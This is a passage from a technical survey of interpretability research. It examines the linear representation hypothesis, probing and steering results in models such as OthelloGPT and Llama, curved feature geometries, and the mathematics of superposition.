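where h(x) is the activation for input x, y(x) is the true value of the feature, ℓ measures the error, E is the average over the data and ε is the tolerance. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left side is the probe's error rate. The definition treats as a separate question whether the model uses the direction.

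This makes each claim refutable, but the tolerance and the measure of error still need to be chosen carefully. With a tolerance of 30 per cent, many mediocre probes would pass. If a feature is present in only 1 per cent of inputs, a probe that always answers "absent", whatever the input, has an error rate of 1 per cent. The definition therefore works only with a sensible measure of error and a null baseline, although it doesn't require either.

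It also covers only half of what Elhage and colleagues meant. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations are sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear map can recover the features from the activations. Even when features are represented linearly, interference can make it harder for a linear map to recover them accurately.

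### The Othello test

The best-known test of the hypothesis used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the tiles played, not the state of the board, but the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

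Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, which was only slightly better than probes of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

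In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model for a different feature, whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives accuracy in per cent at the earliest point they probed and at the best one.

| Probe | Earliest | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
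| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

A baseline that always guesses the most common state of each tile at each point in the game scored 61.8 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the claim that OthelloGPT linearly represents tiles as "mine" or "yours" passes in most layers, but the claim that it linearly represents them as black or white fails in every layer.

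Both results can be true because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then m × p, where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and p can separate the colours, because black occurs both when m and p are 1 and when they are −1, as in the XOR problem. A linear probe can still recognise empty tiles, which make up about half the board on average over a whole game. If it identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 75 per cent of the time, which matches the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

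### Rescue or discovery?

Researchers found the linear result only after changing the definition of the feature, which could look like saving the hypothesis from a failed test. Anyone with enough freedom to redefine features can do this. If a network stored the colour of each disc, one could define "mine" as a complicated feature, and if it stored "mine", one could define colour that way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for calculating gravity.

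Here, though, "discovery" is the better description. The new feature is simple and suits the task, because the rules are the same for both players. A model that tracks "mine" and "yours" can use one procedure for both, while one that tracks colours must also track whose turn it is. The new definition also led to correct predictions that didn't depend on the probe's accuracy. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed which moves the model predicted as legal, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

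Nanda argues in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that finding a linear representation beneath an apparently nonlinear one shows that the hypothesis has "real predictive power". The result persuaded at least one sceptic. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* says the original study was unconvincing because a powerful nonlinear probe could work out the board from the moves by itself, which a linear probe could not do.

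If researchers try several definitions of each feature and report only the one that works, the weak version will seem to gain support however networks actually represent concepts. Under Lee and colleagues' scheme, Othello provides one refuted claim and one confirmed claim, and the refutation still counts.

### Where researchers have found directions

Lee and colleagues collect positive results for a wide range of features. The table lists some of these features and where in the model their directions were clearest.

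| Feature | Models | Clearest directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, two Pythia models | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places, release dates | Llama 2, Pythia | Little further improvement after about halfway |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Three models with seven billion weights | Middle layers |
| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other behaviours | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama-2-13B | 15th layer, in a 28-layer model |
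| Gender, plurals, translation, countries and capitals | Llama-2-7B | Last layer, the only one examined |

Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a "truth direction" that let a linear probe distinguish true statements from false ones across many topics. However, the study that found directions for gender and plurals did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

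These results leave little doubt that the weak version is true. They are weak evidence about how common directions are, because researchers tend to study features for which they expect to find a direction.

### The causal inner product

In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues gave an influential mathematical account of directions in the last layer. There, a language model scores each possible next word y after a text x by multiplying two vectors, λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. After a text such as "He is the", the model's preference between two words is

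log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

because the term that makes all the probabilities add up to one cancels. The difference between the output vectors is therefore a direction that measures exactly how strongly the model prefers "queen" to "king". This follows from the design and holds for any two words. The hypothesis is that about the same direction also separates "man" from "woman" and "actor" from "actress".

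Park and colleagues wanted a single account of three senses of "direction": the shared offset between pairs of words, the direction in which a probe measures a concept, and the direction one adds to change the concept. But a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all predictions unchanged.

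For example, suppose A doubles the first coordinate of each output vector, and we halve the first coordinate of each activation to compensate. A measuring direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a steering direction (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The two directions were identical and now have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the model behaves exactly as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. They regard the hypothesis as a family of claims that do not automatically support one another.

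The causal inner product is Park and colleagues' rule for measuring angles. It makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. For example, "king" has both a feminine counterpart and a French one. Under this rule, the directions for measuring and steering a concept are the same. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for a range of concepts, and the directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular.

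But random directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. Satvik Golechha and a co-author pointed out in 2024 that random concepts could therefore pass the same check. With another colleague, they also showed that whitening, which rescales vectors so they vary equally in all directions, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent.

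Park and colleagues responded with a test on categories. The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but this was no longer so when they replaced "animal" with a random vector r. Lee and colleagues object that the random comparison was bound to fail. Since v(mammal)·r is close to zero,

(v(mammal) − r)·r ≈ −‖r‖²

which cannot be zero unless r is. A null baseline is useful only if it could have matched the real result. The objections undermine the evidence from right angles, but not the evidence that many word pairs share a direction or that adding it changes the intended concept in the model's output.

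### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Park and colleagues' derivation applies only to the final activation, because that is the only one the model multiplies directly by the output vectors. A related theory by Yibo Jiang and colleagues of how training on next-word prediction encourages linear structure has the same restriction, so neither result implies anything about earlier layers.

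Yet in most experiments, the clearest directions appear in the middle of the model, and several of the nonlinear representations that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues regard this as an open problem. Other researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers produce better representations in general, but these do not explain why the representations should be more linear.

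Part of the puzzle may arise because the theory and the experiments study different features. The theory concerns pairs of words that the model might output next, while the experiments on middle layers mostly concern properties of a whole text, such as its sentiment or politics. Testing the same features at every layer, with the same probes and baselines, would show how much of the puzzle remains. Until then, the last-layer theorems cannot justify using linear methods elsewhere in a model.

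### Frequency in the training data

Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked when linear relations appear instead of looking for further examples. They took facts such as "the capital of France is Paris" and tried to predict the model's final vector for the object (Paris) from an earlier vector for the subject (France):

h(object) ≈ W·h(subject) + b

with the same W and b for every country. This is a looser kind of linearity than in the word analogies, where W does nothing and the whole relation is a single offset b. Earlier work had found that such maps capture some relations, such as countries and capitals, but not others, such as companies and their chief executives, even though models had learned both well.

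Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps tended to work when the subjects and objects often occurred together in the training data, and to fail when they rarely did. This suggests that a model can know a fact without representing the relation linearly. It also suggests that the positive results are biased, since researchers are most likely to choose familiar examples. Lee and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether frequency causes linearity or whether other factors also matter. Training otherwise identical models on data with different frequencies could help settle this.

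### Two statistical tests

Lee and colleagues identify only two studies that formally test the hypothesis against a null hypothesis. Zhijin Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings combine attributes such as gender, age and occupation by adding directions. They compared the real data with data in which they had randomly reassigned the attributes among the embeddings. The additive pattern fitted the real data significantly better and predicted new combinations better.

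Patrik Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes could read properties such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They used photographs that people had labelled for these properties. The probes did significantly better than chance.

Both studies include the comparison that most of the positive results lack, but even a weak effect can be statistically significant. If a property is present in half of 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 52 per cent is four standard errors above chance, yet a probe that weak would hardly justify saying that the property is represented as a direction. A significant result also does not show that a linear account is better than a nonlinear one. Both tests depend on assumptions about how the data would look without linear structure, and neither study examined the middle layers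 of a language model, where researchers most often rely on directions.

### Testing the hypothesis and assuming it

Lee and colleagues classify papers by how they use the hypothesis. They list 20 papers that test it empirically: 11 report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, one studies when it holds, and two are the statistical tests. About twice as many papers, 42, assume the hypothesis. Of these, 38 use it to justify a method, such as sparse autoencoders or steering, and five derive theoretical results from it, with one paper in both groups. Two papers both test and assume the hypothesis.

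These numbers describe only the papers that the survey chose to classify, not all of the hundreds that use the term. Papers that assume the hypothesis can still report sound observations, and a steering vector that works will still work even if some other feature is nonlinear. But a probe or sparse autoencoder that detects only directions cannot show what a nonlinear method would find.

### Outcomes

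| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Networks represent some features as directions | Linear probes with baselines, and interventions, in OthelloGPT; probes and steering in many language models | Confirmed |
| Each relation between words corresponds to one constant offset | Analogy tests with simple baselines | Refuted as stated; many inflections and a few factual relations come close |
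| OthelloGPT represents black and white discs as directions | Linear probes at every layer | Refuted as stated |
| OthelloGPT represents "mine" and "yours" as directions | Linear probes and interventions | Confirmed |
| Models give independent concepts perpendicular directions | Angles under the causal inner product, which random vectors can match | Untested |
| Frequent co-occurrence in training data makes relations linear | Correlation in two language models | Confirmed in a narrower form: the two go together, but the cause is unknown |
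| The theory of linear structure in the last layer also explains directions in the middle layers | None | Untested |

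## Where does the claim about directions fail?

Networks represent some features as directions, but the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that they represent all features this way, so it fails if even one feature needs several dimensions at once. Methods that rely on directions can also fail because a probe may detect a property in the activations even if the model never uses it.

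### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that a single direction cannot represent. They looked for irreducible features, which cannot be split into either independent parts or parts that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude together need two dimensions but do not qualify, because they are independent and can each have a direction. By grouping similar sparse autoencoder latents, the researchers found that both models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

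Adding days on such a circle would work like the clock arithmetic of the small networks trained on modular addition. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so if Monday is at 0 degrees, four days after Friday is 411.4, the same position as 51.4, or Tuesday. If the days were the numbers 0 to 6 on a line, Friday plus four would be 8, and the model would need a further step to subtract 7. On the circle, moving forward by n days is a rotation, which handles the end of the week automatically:

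(cos θ, sin θ) → (cos(θ + 2πn/7), sin(θ + 2πn/7))

One coordinate is not enough, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then edited the activation at the day's name, moving its point on the circle to another day's position and replacing everything else with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore holds nearly everything about the day that the rest of the computation needs. The experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle.

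The positions between days on the circle of weekdays may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous measure of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move between "late" and "early", along a direction outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day is thus closer to an ordinary direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

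Gupta and colleagues also steered activations around the circle at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of settling between them. Llama seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, though, so this may not apply to a continuous concept like colour.

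### Numbers and other curves

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a approximately as

h(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …]

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 37 and 47 share a position because they end in the same digit, and the first term, a itself, tells them apart. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase.

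They tested the helix by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, patching in the helix's reconstruction of the activation for the right number, and measuring how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in a reconstruction that kept only the directions along which the activations vary most.

| Problem | Whole activation | Main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
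|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved most of what the models needed. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than the main directions on the last three problems, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix does not capture.

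Curves also appear outside arithmetic. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small places the years of the twentieth century along a winding curve in nearly perfect order. They also showed that Mistral's circles of days and months bend into a third dimension, which flat plots had hidden. They argue that these representations are curved because this lets later layers compute more with linear operations. For example, if z runs from 0 in 1900 to 1 in 1999, a linear operation on a straight-line representation can only produce values that rise or fall steadily with z. If the representation also contains z², a linear operation can compute z − z², which is highest in the middle of the century.

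The most detailed example is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to keep count of the characters in the current line. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variation takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, because some weighted sum of the coordinates rises almost steadily along the curve. An accurate linear probe therefore does not show that the representation lies along a single direction.

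When Gurnee and colleagues changed the count within these six dimensions, the model broke the line at different points. The curvature helps the model detect the end of the line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line width, and they respond strongly when the line is nearly full. If both quantities were on straight lines, their product would keep growing with the count, with no peak to signal the end of the line. In the final step, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

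### Codes that use size instead of direction

Circles, helices and curves all lie in a few dimensions of their own. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that does not. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep what they need in a single vector, to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. The largest networks stored each position in its own subspace. The smallest used the same directions for every position and recorded the order by size. In simplified form, the sequence "b, d, a" becomes

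h = e_b + 0.1·e_d + 0.01·e_a

where e_b is the direction for the token "b". The network outputs the strongest token, removes it, and then finds the next strongest, which is why the researchers compare the code to an onion. No direction corresponds to "the second token is d", because the same direction at another size would mean that "d" came earlier or later.

Researchers tested three accounts of how a network stores a sequence of tokens. They used each account to change stored tokens, then checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence.

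| Account of the code | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Onion | 87% | 91% | 94% |

The onion edits also worked in large networks that had separate subspaces, so their success alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that both linear accounts failed completely in the small network, even though that network repeated 97 per cent of sequences correctly. The code suits only tasks in which the network reads a sequence in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers. They suspect it could occur there, because large language models also have to fit many features into limited space.

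### What a wider definition rules out

The usual reply to the circle is that it lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear object. Engels and colleagues accept this and say that they were arguing only against one-dimensional features. Yao and colleagues also regard circles as compatible with linearity. Modell and colleagues write the wider hypothesis as

h = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where ρ₁ is the strength of the first feature and v₁ is a vector of length 1 that can point anywhere within that feature's own subspace. The original hypothesis is the special case in which each v is fixed.

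The wider version still makes two substantial claims: features add together, and each has its own subspace. Onion codes violate the second, because all positions share the same directions. But the wider version is informative only if the subspaces are small, since every possible code satisfies the definition if a subspace can be as large as the whole activation space.

The claim also needs a rule about what counts as one feature. In OthelloGPT, the colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and each of these properties could have its own direction. One could then count a failed prediction as a success by calling the plane they span the subspace for colour. Requiring features to be irreducible prevents this as long as the two properties are roughly independent, because the plane then splits into two ordinary features.

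The wider version is less useful in practice because it gives no reason to expect that a single probe direction captures a feature, or that adding a single vector changes the feature cleanly.

### Structures that form without being used

GPT-2's activations for days and months form circles, but the model answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. Something other than calendar arithmetic must have produced the circles. One explanation is that neighbouring days occur in similar contexts in ordinary text, and training reproduces these similarities in the activations. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for how a structure forms and how the model uses it.

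Even a model that can do the arithmetic may not use the circle to do it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months as a circle at the word "August". But it combines the two inputs at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18, and the circle for the answer does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. In between, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

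When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a months question into an addition problem made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Months questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is September. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

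The findings of Feucht et al. and Engels et al. about what the circle contains are compatible. Changing the circle at the name of the day changes which day the model starts from, but the model can still convert that day to an ordinary number before adding. The intervention showed that the model gets the starting day from the circle, though many readers took this as evidence that the model also calculates with the circle. So far, the evidence for base-10 addition comes from one model and from questions that count forward.

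The result for line breaking is less clear. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes deleting an idealised helix for character counts from a model's fifth layer. The deletion had little effect at ordinary line widths but increased errors on wider lines. The helix fitted the activations poorly over the full range of counts, with an R² of 0.18, so the model may rely on parts of the representation that the deletion left in place.

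### Steering along lines and curves

Steering is the most common practical use of directions, and its results are uneven. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on a wide range of behaviours and found that the effect varied greatly from one prompt to another. For some behaviours, a vector that worked on average had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. An average success rate therefore does not reliably predict whether steering will work on a particular prompt.

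One possible reason the claim fails is that some features are curved. A straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle of weekdays, where the model's activations rarely lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared this path with one along a curve fitted through the days. Llama-3.1-8B's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve, but on the straight path probability jumped between non-neighbouring days and sometimes went to unrelated words. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight path took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its normal ones as the curved path did.

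This comparison favours the curve because the curve was built to pass through the average activations for the days in between. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. However, they had steered in layer 28, close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that steering along the curve in layer 2 produced sudden steps on the same prompts. Curved steering also requires a concept with known, ordered values, so we can't infer much from these results about refusal or honesty, where researchers most often use steering.

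Directions can also change with the preceding text. Wurgaft and colleagues used prompts that list arbitrary words in the order a random walk visits them on a grid. After enough text, the activations for these words form the same grid, so the vector from one word to another depends on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays are more stable. Across thousands of web excerpts, context mostly moves the activations for all seven days together and preserves their arrangement. A steering vector for "one day later" might therefore transfer between ordinary texts, but researchers cannot assume the same of every concept.

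### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An intervention is better evidence of use than a probe, but only if it changes the intended property and nothing else. Marc Canby and colleagues (2025) split this requirement in two. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes others. They combine the two as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

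An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.1 has a reliability of only 0.18. Every method tested gained one at the expense of the other, and nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. If a linear edit has no effect, the model may still use the property, because the edit may have left much of it intact.

The opposite error is also possible. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on whether a property is present, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but later layers would respond to it. Consider the diagonal direction (1, 1). Patching along this direction from an input at (1, 0) into one at (−1, 0) gives

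(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes. The diagonal passes both tests because it predicts the property and controls the output, even though the model never used the property. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that some sound explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples resulted largely from how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated.

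Feucht and colleagues also searched for subspaces by optimisation, so the objection could apply to their work. Their conclusion is safer because it does not depend on patching alone. The model also gave the specific wrong answers they predicted from it, and removing the 28 neurons confirmed it separately.

Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that dropping the restriction to linear subspaces, which might seem to solve these problems, would make the test worthless. Researchers often check whether a network carries out an algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the activations and then changing those parts. If the matching can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network matches almost any algorithm. As long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough function can encode what the algorithm would do with each input and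 map that answer to an activation that makes the network produce it. In their experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task perfectly, although the models could not do the task.

Restricting the search to linear subspaces therefore helps make a positive result informative, but it also makes the result depend on an assumption that is sometimes false. A researcher who searched the small recurrent networks only for linear subspaces would have concluded that they stored no positions at all. The best compromise so far is to fix a simple nonlinear form in advance and compare it with a baseline that could have matched it. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this, using shuffled numbers as the baseline. Csordás and colleagues did something similar when they removed the learned scaling from their onion edits, and accuracy fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

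### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All features are single directions | Interventions on circles, helices and curves in language models | Refuted as stated |
| In every neural network, each feature has a small subspace of its own | Interventions in small recurrent networks | Refuted as stated |
| In large language models, each feature has a small subspace of its own | Many examples that fit, but no systematic search for exceptions | Untested |
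| The circle of weekdays represents continuous time | Steering and observation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B | Refuted as stated; it behaves like seven separate states |
| Models that have a circle of months add months by rotating it | Patching and ablation in Llama-3.1-8B | Refuted as stated |
| If a probe can read a property, the model uses it | Circles in GPT-2, which cannot do the task; steering between weekdays | Refuted as stated |
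| Adding a concept's direction shifts the output towards that concept | Steering tests on many behaviours | Confirmed in a narrower form: often on average, but not for every prompt |
| Steering along a fitted curve gives more natural outputs than steering along a line | Interventions with ordered concepts | Confirmed in a narrower form: smooth near the output, but in steps from early layers |

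## Do networks store more features than they have dimensions?

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, where each feature is a direction. Small networks trained on artificial data do this. The evidence that large language models do it is much weaker, because most of it would look the same if the hypothesis were false.

### Why training can favour overlap

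The toy model of Elhage and colleagues squeezes n features into d dimensions and rebuilds them as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature is zero with probability S (the sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, this linear network kept the d most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The reason is visible in its loss, which behaves like

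Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows whenever directions overlap. In a linear network, the gain from squeezing in an extra feature never exceeds the cost of the interference.

The ReLU removes some of this interference. When only feature i is active, with a value of 1, it adds Wⱼ·Wᵢ to the read-out for feature j, which should be zero. If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, the ReLU sets the read-out to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors, but it shrinks the true values too. Interference then matters mainly when several features are active together, which rarely happens if they are sparse.

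As sparsity rises, features abruptly start sharing dimensions, the least important first and the most important last. With two features and one dimension, the network can ignore the second feature, give it the whole dimension, or store the two in opposite directions, and the best choice switches suddenly as sparsity and importance vary. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and distinguishes two cases. In partial representation, the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. In full representation, it stores them all.

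When all features matter equally, their directions form pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs of different directions must add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For five features in two dimensions this minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon reaches exactly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model, and a later variant with a different loss tended to form one large overlapping group instead. The sharing of dimensions is therefore a more general finding than the shapes.

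### Two features in one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

The read-out is exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, they cancel, h is 0, and the read-out misses both. This happens with probability p², so that is the mean squared error for each feature. R² measures how much of a feature's variance, here p(1 − p), the read-out explains:

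R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, R² is 0.89. With p = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear read-out does much worse. Its best possible R² for f₁ is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of h. A linear probe on this layer would therefore reach an R² of at most 1/2 for each of two features that the network can recover almost perfectly.

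Sharing must also produce less error than storing f₁ alone. If the network stores only f₁ and always estimates f₂ as 0, its total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison sets the estimate to f₂'s average value, p. This lowers the error to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate why sparsity is essential. They represent red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same position as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no read-out can distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point represents only one mixture.

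### How many features fit

The number of features a layer can store depends on how many are active at once, k, and on the kind of read-out used to recover them. The table gives the approximate number of dimensions needed for n features, ignoring constant factors.

| Read-out | Dimensions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | Every combination of k features, with a small error in each |
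| Linear map, bias and ReLU | k² log n for every combination; k log n for nearly all random ones | Which features are active |
| Search for the sparsest explanation of h | k log(n/k) | Every combination, exactly |

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a linear map needs nearly k² log n dimensions, where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at the same time. Because log n grows so slowly, the total number of features can be exponential in the width of the layer. The number active at once is more limited, because the required dimensions grow with its square. The search in the last row, which comes from a branch of signal processing called compressed sensing, can handle far more simultaneously active features, but a single network layer has no obvious way to carry it out.

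The same work shows that a bias and a ReLU hardly help if the read-out has to work for every combination of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that such a read-out does much better on typical combinations. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and with all constants set to 1, their formulas allow about 17 active features in the worst case and about 300 for nearly all random combinations. Much of the quadratic growth in the number of dimensions needed therefore comes from rare combinations that might never occur in ordinary text.

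Another theorem seems to contradict these results, but it measures error differently. It shows that when n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear read-outs from d dimensions can explain at most d/n of the variance on average. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the average R² cannot exceed 0.1. However, a feature that equals 1 in one input out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest has a variance of only about 0.0001. If its read-out is always off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01, which is 100 times the variance, so R² is −99. Counting values above 0.5 as "present" would still give the right answer for every input. Whether a layer holds more features than dimensions can therefore depend on whether a researcher uses R² or classification accuracy.

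Feature directions also do not need to be nearly perpendicular. For example, a network could store "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. A probe along (1, −1) responds to "cat" but not to "happy", and a probe along (0, 1) does the opposite. Only the probe for each feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Measuring the angles between candidate features is therefore a poor test of whether a network could distinguish them.

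### Storing features and computing with them

Computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) about networks of fixed depth whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of outputs, each indicating whether two particular features are both present. With m neurons per layer, the list can have at most about m²/log m outputs, whereas the same layer could store exponentially many features. The list is limited because the weights have to specify which outputs the network computes, and a layer of m neurons has only about m² weights.

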